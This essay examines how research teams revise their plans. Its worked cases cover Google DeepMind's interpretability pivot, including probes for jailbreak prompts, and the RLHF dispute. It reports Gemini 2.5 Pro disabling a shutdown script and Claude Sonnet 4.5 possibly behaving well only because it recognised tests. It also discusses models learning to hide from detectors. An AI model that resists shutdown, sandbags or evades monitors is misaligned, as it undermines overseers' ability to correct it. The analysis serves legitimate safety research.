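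Willroth and Atherton (2024) designed a table for reporting departures, with one row for each. Researchers using it state what kind of change they made, why, and when. They copy out the original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. They choose the timing from five options, which range from before data collection to after they knew the results of the original analysis. Late changes carry a greater risk of bias because the researchers may have chosen them in light of the results.

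A separate part of the table covers choices the plan left open. In one of their own studies, Willroth and Atherton had planned to examine how rural a person's surroundings were, but hadn't specified whether to treat this as a scale or as three categories. They disclosed the gap and ran the analysis both ways. Theories of change have many such gaps. For instance, the lie-detector team may never have specified in its application how many developers had to use the probe for the project to count as a success.

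Researchers have some reason to fear disclosing changes to their plans. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from the plan would damage their credibility. Of those who had preregistered one, 17% said this had happened to them.

But hiding a change seems to be riskier. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 journal editors how a departure would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average answer was 3.3, slightly better than neutral, if the researchers disclosed and explained it, and 1.3 if somebody discovered it during peer review. Only a fifth of the editors they approached took part, and these may have been the ones who cared most about openness. The editors were also saying what they would do, and they may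 act differently in practice. A funder can remove the doubt by telling teams in advance how she will treat a disclosed revision.

The old plan should stay where people can find it. According to *Update your preregistration*, PsychArchives doesn't let researchers edit a registered plan. To change it before they have had access to the data, they submit a new version with a short description of the changes. The archive gives the new version a new date and keeps the old version.

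Evaluators of development programmes keep simpler logs. The published account of the Ghana mental health programme gives the date of the first review, the component the team added, and the outcomes that stayed the same. A line or two like that is enough for a small repair, but replacing the whole route needs a fuller record.

### The revision notice

A *revision notice* is a dated page on which a team records that it has replaced one route with another. It has seven entries. The lie-detector team's notice might look like this.

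| Entry | Notice of month 13 |
|---|---|
| Old route | Developers test models with the probe before release. This was nearly the whole case in the month 0 application. |
| Evidence | In month 12 the probe did no better than a simple baseline. This counts against the old route but does not support the new one. The team has no evidence about training that it lacked in month 0. |
| New route | Ten visiting students join the team in the second year, and about four of them go on to do safety research that they would not otherwise have done. |
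| When first considered | Month 0, in one sentence under "other benefits". It became the whole case in month 13, after the team knew the result. |
| Alternatives compared | Stopping now. A purpose-built training programme for the same 4 person-years, which the team guesses would be worth 10 units, against 6 for this plan. Funding a group that already trains researchers, which the team has not looked into. |
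| Failure condition | Month 18: fewer than six of the ten students solve a small research problem competently without help, in which case the team stops and returns the remaining money. Month 48: the trainees doing safety research do not outnumber those in the comparison group by at least three, in which case the team stops citing training as a reason to fund lie detection. A named outsider judges both. |
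| Past claims that no longer stand | The application's claim that developers could use the probe to decide whether to release a model. The month 5 talk's suggestion that they could use it to monitor deployed models. |

The last entry is easy to forget once the team has moved on and nobody asks about the old claims. But someone who heard the talk in month 5 may still be planning to use the probe. The team should tell the talk's organisers about the revision and add a note to any page where the old claim still appears.

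By the team's own figures, the same money would do more good in a purpose-built programme, and the evidence entry shows that the team learned nothing new about training before adopting it. After writing this down in the notice, the team may well ask for something else. If it sends the request anyway, the funder can see the weak points without searching for them.

Each member should sign the notice and add a personal estimate of how likely the team is to meet the condition. If two members say 80% and two say 30%, an average of 55% would hide a disagreement the funder should know about. The funder should also use her own copy of the application to check the entry on when the team first considered the route, since a team can misremember dates.

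The team should publish the notice before the second year's work begins, as a new version of the application, and keep the old version available beside it. If it waits until month 23, it will already know how the students are doing and can set a threshold they have passed, then present it as a prediction. If the team later needs to change the condition, it should publish another dated notice before anyone has seen the results that the condition covers.

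## Worked case: DeepMind's interpretability team changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up its main ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead do whatever work it thought would most help advanced AI go well, and measure progress on practical tasks. Unlike the lie-detector team, this team is real, and it published enough along the way for an outsider to apply all four tests.

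### The original hope

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations and its weights (the numbers set during training). The most ambitious goal is to work out everything a network does, much as a programmer might recover a program's source code from the compiled file. One obstacle is that a single activation rarely means anything on its own, because a network represents each concept with many activations, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

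A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small two-part network for untangling them. The encoder turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. The decoder uses that list to approximate the original activations. Researchers train the SAE to make this approximation accurate with as few non-zero latents as possible, and hope that each latent will represent one recognisable concept. This sometimes works, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that responds to mentions of living rooms.

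In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. To compare designs, the team measured how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of non-zero latents. This accuracy was easy to improve, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Nanda, who leads the team, later admitted that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

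### The test on harmful prompts

The team then looked for a useful task that SAEs could do better than existing methods. It chose detecting harmful intent in user requests, including requests that contain a *jailbreak*, text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The standard method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few SAE latents.

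The team expected the linear probe to outperform the SAE probes on familiar kinds of prompts. It thought the SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some jailbreaks appeared only in the test, and so did some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding instruction in capitals. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

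The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 could, and it also handled new prompts of a familiar kind, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. This was "the opposite of what we predicted", the team wrote. The SAE probes did worse partly because SAEs lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and by less than 0.002 on familiar ones.

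SAEs did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison. That probably helped the linear probe, so the result may be slightly unfair to SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. For each task they chose whichever of five standard methods did best on a validation set, then chose again with SAE probes included. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks the second time, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example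 by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than a standard probe. The study is not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan are among its five authors.

Smith and colleagues described their result as "not enough to pivot on". But other groups had found that SAEs also did poorly at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. The team therefore moved its effort away from improving SAEs but kept them as a tool.

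### The pragmatic approach

The full change of direction came nine months later, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts a project by choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then looks for a proxy task that it can attempt on today's models, where success would make the team believe it had got closer to the North Star.

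Researchers try the simplest methods first, even if these don't examine a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

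In a companion post, Google DeepMind described how such work might do good. The work could establish whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused, fix weak points in other people's safety research, and use probes to build monitors that need little compute.

### The evaluation-awareness example

The team's leading example is a test that another company, Anthropic, ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. It may therefore have behaved well only because it detected the tests.

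To find out, Anthropic's researchers used *steering*, adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the model's activations while it runs. They got some of the directions from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the assistant was being tested and the second that it was talking with a user. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction for "this is a test", which the researchers then subtracted. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results for three sets of scenarios.

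| Scenarios | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Older model, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Google DeepMind overstates this result when it summarises it as showing that the model really misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers tried 14 directions. The highest rate from any direction was 8 to 9%, and most produced 5% or less. Even for a single direction, 8 failures in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

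The effect is probably real, since subtracting ten random directions produced no misbehaviour. Its cause is less clear, because Anthropic could not rule out that the directions also contained something about ethics, and steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

The example is good evidence that people skilled at working with a model's internals can expose a problem that ordinary tests miss, without understanding the model in depth. It is weaker evidence for organising research around proxy tasks. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. By Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

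The example is also not strong evidence against SAEs. Ten of the 14 directions were SAE latents. In a second experiment, with longer simulated conversations, an SAE latent was among the directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

### Critics and replies

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Each message reveals a little, but together they can mislead. Gao thinks full understanding would help most where behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao also expects deep understanding to carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works can tell when it is about to stop working.

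Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can disable everything outside the part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, which are components with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models that it trained to be easy to interpret.

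One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. If the goal is only to understand models better than we do today, the commenter added, it's unclear how that goal differs from the pragmatic one. A defender of Gao answered that pragmatic tools can ultimately achieve less, because using a detector to correct a model tends to make the model hide what the detector looks for. Google DeepMind agrees that some people should continue the ambitious work, but wants to judge that work by practical tasks too.

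The SAE results support DeepMind's position on this last point. SAEs had been improving for a year on a measure internal to the field, but that did not make them useful for detecting harmful prompts. Gao's measures are much stricter, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest of them. That makes them harder to satisfy by accident, but a method could still score well on them without making any AI system safer.

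Proxy tasks are subject to *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted once they optimise it. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such models but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy could mislead, test on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the North Star. This is sensible, but it leaves unclear how to recognise when a proxy has stopped tracking the North Star, especially when the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet.

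*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the objection more precise. Success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations of what the model is doing that would predict success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. The harmful-prompt test partly did this by holding back some jailbreaks, on which a probe that had only memorised the training jailbreaks would have failed. But the test couldn't rule out failure on a future model that represents harmful intent differently.

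Some critics also argue that working with internals is slow, and that if a project survives only by beating simpler methods on some task, researchers will drop projects that teach us how models work but don't improve a score. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In its main example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal had to find it.

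But the colleagues could succeed at that task without learning much about the model's internals, because they could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Marks, one of the researchers, later acknowledged that searching the text by meaning was a good baseline. The team also says that most of its safety-relevant contributions concern methods rather than insights into particular models, which suggests that the critics have identified a real drawback.

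*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, proposes a compromise. It would train AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and make them pass what they learn through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistants would need close to full understanding, but their users would only need answers they could check.

### Test 1: was the new route considered beforehand?

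| Date | Document | Aims at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nanda's longlist | Nearly every benefit anyone had suggested, including auditing models |
| 2024 | Progress update | Scale SAEs to larger models; basic science on SAEs |
| March 2025 | Negative results | Find out whether SAEs are useful in practice; explore other areas |
| December 2025 | Pivot and companion posts | Explain suspicious behaviour, support other safety research, monitor models |

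The team had thought of practical uses by 2022, if only because Nanda's list covered nearly everything, but these uses were not among its main goals in 2024. The harmful-prompt test is better evidence of honest revision. To run it, the team had to decide that SAEs should be judged on a practical task, and it did so before it knew they would fail. It therefore can't have invented the standard to escape the result. The team also credits colleagues, including Rohin Shah, with arguing for many of these ideas well before it accepted them.

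Some of the specific routes were added later for an innocent reason. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had seen almost no evaluation-aware behaviour before 2025, so a plan to suppress it would have been of little use in 2024. The revision passes this test, but it would have passed more clearly if the 2024 update had given practical uses any weight.

### Test 2: did the evidence drive the change?

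The team can fill in all three entries a reviewer would ask for. It had believed that probes built from a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, and the linear probe's score of 0.999 undermined that belief. The same result also supported part of the new plan, because a probe that needs little compute and detects harmful intent almost perfectly is a promising monitor. The lie-detector team had no comparable evidence in favor of training.

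The failure also led the team to stop prioritizing SAEs, since it had treated success on the task as a reason to keep refining them. Before publishing, the team retrained its SAEs on chat data in case the first comparison had been unfair to them, but this closed only about half the gap. The team then reported the failure rather than excusing it by saying only that further work was needed.

Marks argued that the experiment was weak evidence about whether SAEs break activations down correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not give better probes. He also argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, researchers should lower their estimate of interpretability in general, and he counted a linear probe used only for classification as such a method. This second argument bears on the honesty of the revision as well as its merit, because interpretability researchers have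 an obvious motive to blame one tool rather than the whole field. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known defects in SAEs, as well as this experiment. In the December posts, the team partly accepted Marks's wider conclusion by recommending methods that involve no traditional interpretability.

The evidence is weaker on why the team chose this particular replacement. The team gives several reasons for the pivot, including more capable models and slow progress in the field, but then writes that "the strongest argument is that our new approach seems impactful". Shifting to this reason can be legitimate, but it is the hardest one for an outsider to check, and the team is judging its own recent work.

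The team's overall confidence doesn't seem to have fallen either. When asked whether it is just giving up, it concedes that it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but says "we feel great" about its actual goal. But it also says it learned that today's models show behaviour worth studying and that simple methods work surprisingly well on it. The team denies that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google, which may be true, but its report of its own motives is weak evidence.

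The team's decision to give up SAEs as its main line of work clearly passes, but its choice of what to do instead passes less clearly, because Gao had much of the same public evidence and drew a different conclusion.

### Test 3: would the new route have justified starting?

The team says it is really answering the question "how can mech interp researchers have the most impact?", which takes the researchers as given. A funder starting from nothing might not choose specialists in reverse-engineering to detect evaluation awareness or explain suspicious behaviour. For example, explaining why Gemini resisted shutdown took careful reading and a few changes to a prompt.

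The team's partial answer is that its members are used to testing rival explanations of confusing behaviour, and that few other safety researchers know how to work with model internals. The team has also changed what it does, which a team defending its old project under a new name would not have done. Google DeepMind has advertised for applied interpretability researchers who would spend half their time implementing existing methods, for example by helping to build probes that detect users seeking help with cyberattacks.

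The continuation test is easier to pass. The team already has skills, tools and access to the training records of Google's models, and it moved away from SAEs despite its investment in them. But it never compares staying together with the obvious alternative of its members joining other safety teams. So the posts don't show that the new route would have justified creating the team, but they do make a reasonable case for keeping it. A funder would still want to check that case against the alternative.

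### Test 4: what would count as failure?

The team's rules for single projects are unusually strict. Researchers exploring a new idea aim to see signs of progress within two weeks. If they still have no proxy task when their time runs out, they may extend it once and should then stop. The team suggests discussing this decision with someone outside the project.

One rule lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have their results, which weakens the other rules because most ideas will pass some task if there are enough of them. The team does require an objective check, such as correctly predicting what an intervention will do, and this helps if the researchers make the prediction before they run the intervention.

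The team lists beliefs on which the pragmatic approach rests, such as that research should pay off within about ten years. These are useful cruxes, but the team names no result or date that would lead it to conclude that the pivot as a whole was a mistake.

This makes the first year hard to judge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, treats pragmatic interpretability as one of the field's six research programmes. It lists 2024 work on controlling when models refuse requests and Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness among the programme's successes. Both predate the December 2025 announcement, so they can't show what the pivot achieved. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The team evidently picked a problem that would last,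 but this doesn't tell us whether its methods are solving it.

A suitable condition would test whether interpretability researchers really have the advantage they claim. By December 2027, for example, an outside judge could give the team twenty cases of suspicious behaviour whose causes the judge already knows, and give the same cases to other safety researchers with equal time and access. If the team did not explain at least four more of them correctly, it would stop using that advantage as a reason for funding. *Without something of this kind, the revision passes the fourth test for its individual projects and fails it for the approach.*

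## Worked case: the dispute over early work on human feedback

From 2017 to 2020, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on training AI systems with human feedback, a method the company later used in ChatGPT. In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, he published his reasons for doing this work. Critics have since disputed whether the reasons were good and whether he was only defending a decision that had turned out badly. Unlike Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Christiano announced no change of course. He wrote that he still stood behind his original justification, so a reviewer first has to find out whether he revised anything.

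### How the method works

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs from a model, over many pairs. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score outputs so as to predict these choices. In the usual formula, if one output scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d), or about 73% for a one-point lead. The first model then produces many new outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. People have to judge only a small fraction of these outputs. The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate good examples, usually written by people.

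### Christiano's reasons

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected trouble with this, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until it could seize control. But he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought expensive human judgement was impractical anyway, and so weren't interested in the deeper problems. He gives three reasons for starting with RLHF:

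- **Basic solutions come first.** It is hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw in RLHF when nobody has built it, and researchers learn more from a working system than from arguing about an imaginary one.
- **Later methods need the same ingredients.** Methods of *scalable oversight* are meant to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of another AI. Both methods train AI on judgements that are expensive to collect, as RLHF does.
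- **The work builds practical experience** in turning ideas about alignment into working systems.

He hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and then move on quickly to *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants. He hoped to have a prototype of that by the end of the year. By his account, both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He also says that RLHF research isn't automatically good, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

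### The reasons given earlier

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. Around then, he was writing about approval-directed agents, scalable control and similar ideas in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. One early post, *Efficient feedback*, comes very close to the 2017 method. It proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings of a system's answers, then using the evaluator to train the system. It also suggests that people might compare answers instead of scoring them, because scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved.

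The post gives two reasons for making human feedback cheaper. The first is that some approaches to safety need a great deal of human involvement, and cheaper feedback would make them more competitive with approaches that need less. This is close to Christiano's point about shared ingredients. The second is that researchers could start studying those approaches immediately, which is close to his point about basic solutions. The post says less about practical experience, though it does say that making the method work would be "both challenging and informative".

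The 2017 announcements open with a different reason. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* calls the method one step towards safe AI, because people who write a goal by hand may get it slightly wrong, with dangerous results. DeepMind, whose safety team collaborated on the work, gave the same reason in *Learning through human feedback* (2017). The method used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But DeepMind also reported that the method failed completely on a couple of Atari games, and that some tasks took thousands of comparisons, too many for real-world use.

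Later documents connect the method to a larger plan. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed to align AI agents by learning from users' feedback what they want, then training the agent to achieve it. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* (2019) said that the team wanted to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

| What Christiano argued in 2023 | Earlier record |
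|---|---|
| Basic solutions come first | Partly in *Efficient feedback*, which wants to make research possible at once |
| Later methods need the same ingredients | Clearly in *Efficient feedback* |
| The work builds practical experience | At most a hint in *Efficient feedback* |
| RLHF mattered little commercially, and others would have developed it anyway | Not in *Efficient feedback*; Christiano and a critic recall earlier conversations about it |
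| Avoiding RLHF would have led to faster progress later | Not in *Efficient feedback* |

So Christiano probably didn't invent his main reasons after ChatGPT. The Arbital copy of *Efficient feedback* has no date or author's name, though, so a careful reviewer would look for an archived original. We also can't tell from the documents how much weight he gave each reason, since public announcements naturally lead with whatever is easiest to explain.

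The last two rows of the table answer accusations that few people were making in 2015, so it isn't suspicious that those answers came later. But the case for RLHF always depended on its side effects being tolerable, and the dispute is largely about whether Christiano changed his mind about those side effects.

### Habryka's challenge

In his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important commercially at that point and that imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that at least half of that effect was due to RLHF.

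Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. ChatGPT talked directly to users, anyone could try it, and it revealed two years of progress that most people had missed. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka wasn't convinced by this example, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have listened to arguments against RLHF. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

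Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept $10 billion out of a total that large. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

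In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users. Habryka had seen an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and he took the episode as evidence that supervised fine-tuning couldn't produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the fine-tuning badly, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Bing did. We can't tell from one case whether the method or the execution was at fault.

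Habryka also said that the earlier arguments had been different. He remembered telling people for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI. As he recalled, Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely, because if RLHF were that valuable, companies would already have been working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering and that it might be worth looking through their old comments. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start on the next thing. In that reply he didn't say whether he had also predicted a small commercial effect. Both men were relying on memory, which hindsight bias distorts, and an old comment would be better evidence than either recollection.

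### The InstructGPT comparison

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, discussed the dispute in *What just happened?*. He found Christiano's claim about imitation "very suspect" and cited InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF before ChatGPT. Labelers hired by OpenAI preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

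Ngo mistakenly describes the larger model as one that had been through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI compared ordinary GPT-3 with a small model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. The result shows that the two kinds of training together help a great deal, but not how much RLHF adds to imitation, which is what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, raised another objection, that the small model may have learned its labellers' particular tastes because OpenAI had trained it to please them. OpenAI did get similar results from labellers who had supplied no training data, which partly answers this. Ngo at first wrote that the objection didn't change his point much, but when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that it might greatly reduce the factor of 100.

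More direct evidence came earlier, in 2020, when OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF wrote better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised learning. Part of the gain came from length, because the labellers liked long summaries and the RLHF models learned to write them as long as the rules allowed. Still, the result fits poorly with "nearly as well", and it came from Christiano's own team. But summarising is only one task, and in head-to-head comparisons of two later GPT-3 models, Christiano saw a real but modest advantage for the one with RLHF.

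### The next step that was slow to come

Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a method of scalable oversight, and they justified RLHF as a first step towards such methods. Ngo's larger complaint is that, "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither went very far. In his view, the engineering they did differs very little from what a far-sighted person trying to make AI as capable as possible would have done.

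The dispute depends partly on what counts as the next step after human feedback. Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback in its training with feedback from AI systems. Ngo sees this as abandoning the original plan, because people no longer have a principled way to check the results. But Christiano had always allowed for AI help with evaluation, and in 2023 he was still recommending feedback that combined human and AI work. A defender of Christiano could count Anthropic's methods as a partial success.

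Christiano had already conceded part of the point. In the 2023 discussion, he said he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He said the most compelling argument against his work having mattered was based on this error. According to that argument, researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models.

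Ngo also asks who that somebody else would have been. Researchers who said they were motivated by alignment worked on the early RLHF chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If each group went ahead because it thought another would do it anyway, they could have slowed the technology down by agreeing to wait. Christiano answers that commercial teams would have got there eventually, which is very likely true but doesn't establish how much later that would have been.

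### Overhangs

One of Christiano's replies to the charge of speeding up AI is that refusing to develop RLHF would create an *overhang*, unused potential that could cause a sudden jump later. Computers would keep improving and models would keep growing, but people would underestimate what the models could do. Once somebody made the models useful, investment would surge and progress would be abrupt. Christiano thought this effect would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

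Ngo objects that people can use this argument to defend speeding up almost anything. Someone who wants better algorithms can say that chip supply will limit progress later, and someone who wants more chips can say the same about algorithms. Between them, safety researchers have found reasons to accelerate algorithms, investment, public awareness and much else. If they all succeed, little will be left to slow progress later. He thinks the simplest assumption is that work done earlier lets people do more work afterwards.

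A commenter under *What just happened?* replied that Ngo had answered the wrong argument. The commenter said everyone agrees that early work brings advanced AI sooner, but the argument is that AI would then pass more slowly through the dangerous range, because fewer chips would be available at that point. On this view, the months spent in that range are especially valuable because researchers can study nearly dangerous systems directly and governments are more likely to act.

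This version of the argument is coherent, but nobody knows the numbers that determine whether it favours early work. In this invented example, a month in the dangerous range is worth two ordinary months.

| | RLHF early | RLHF late, case 1 | RLHF late, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the dangerous range | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Months within it | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| Value, in ordinary months | 156 | 154 | 158 |

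Developing RLHF early was right in case 1 and wrong in case 2. The cases differ by two months in the length of a counterfactual period. The commenter also conceded that impressive early products might attract money for more chips, in which case early work might not lengthen the dangerous period.

Since then, investment in chips has grown enormously. Many safety researchers also now take seriously the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software without new hardware. Ngo argues that if this happens, a limited supply of chips would no longer be much protection. The commenter replied that even then, progress would be slower with fewer chips, so the dispute remains open.

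### Keeping the counterfactual accounts consistent

Nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without Christiano. The people involved also influenced one another, so removing one of them changes what the others would have done. Estimates of what would have happened without him leave a lot of room for motivated reasoning, and Ngo thinks he can't show that the work did more harm than good for the same reason.

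A reviewer can check whether an estimate uses the same counterfactual for benefits and harms. Suppose that without Christiano, others would have developed RLHF 12 months later. He then deserves credit only for what safety researchers gained from having it 12 months early, and blame only for the harm of those same 12 months. He can't claim all the research that RLHF made possible while excusing the harm because others would have done it anyway. One of Ngo's commenters called this asymmetry a kind of accounting fraud. A critic makes the opposite mistake by blaming Christiano for everything ChatGPT set off while giving him no credit for RLHF's safety benefits because others would have produced them.

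Christiano is mostly consistent about this. When someone told him in 2023 that the work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, he answered that doing things sooner matters and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He estimated the harm at a few days but didn't estimate the benefit. The delay in scalable oversight makes the benefit look smaller, because getting RLHF early didn't help researchers much if the methods meant to follow it needed far larger models.

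### Replies to Ngo

No reply under Ngo's post is identifiably from Christiano, Irving or Leike. The fullest defence comes from Marks, who now leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he has a stake in the answer, as he acknowledges. He argues that skipping RLHF would have been bad science, because if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether human feedback alone would have done as well. Marks thinks most of Christiano's arguments look solid in retrospect, but that the ones about overhangs look "bad or half-baked".

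Marks also asked for a proper account of the benefits, because today's models could do much more damage than they do and safety work may deserve some of the credit. Ngo answered that much of what had gone well was luck, and that he didn't trust anyone to work out the counterfactuals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised the 2020 work on summaries when it came out, particularly for measuring how the results got worse when a model pushed the reward model's score too high. Ngo also said this praise moved him a little from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

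### The four tests

Christiano's main route passes the first test, because he wanted better human feedback as a foundation for more ambitious oversight long before anyone criticised him for ChatGPT. The test can't settle whether his view of the side effects changed, because the only evidence so far is two people's memories.

The second test needs adapting, because Christiano kept his route. A reviewer can ask instead whether his confidence fell when the evidence went against him. He admitted that the next methods had arrived late, and accepted Habryka's figure for investment once he understood it. But he never said how much less valuable the work now seemed. Habryka did better on this, because when he read that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, he said he had raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

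The result of the start test depends on which reason for the work is tested. Practical experience alone would not have justified the work, since almost any engineering project provides it. Preparing for scalable oversight could have justified it in 2017, when Christiano expected a prototype within about 18 months. A funder who knew how long the wait would be might have preferred to begin later, or to pay for research that small models could support. Christiano had considered having a program supply the feedback. That would have shown whether a practical amount of feedback was enough, but Amodei persuaded him that using real people would be more compelling.

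On the fourth test, Christiano names a serious crux, accepting that most of the benefits of RLHF aren't real if training AI on human evaluations can't work even with improvements. But he doesn't say what result, or by what date, would show that it can't work. His target of an amplification prototype by the end of 2018 had a date but no agreed consequence for missing it. In 2017 he could have committed to stop using later methods to justify RLHF unless, by the end of 2020, one of them had beaten plain RLHF on questions that the human judges couldn't answer unaided. Ngo's criticism needs a threshold too, because "never came" leaves room to dismiss any advance as too small.

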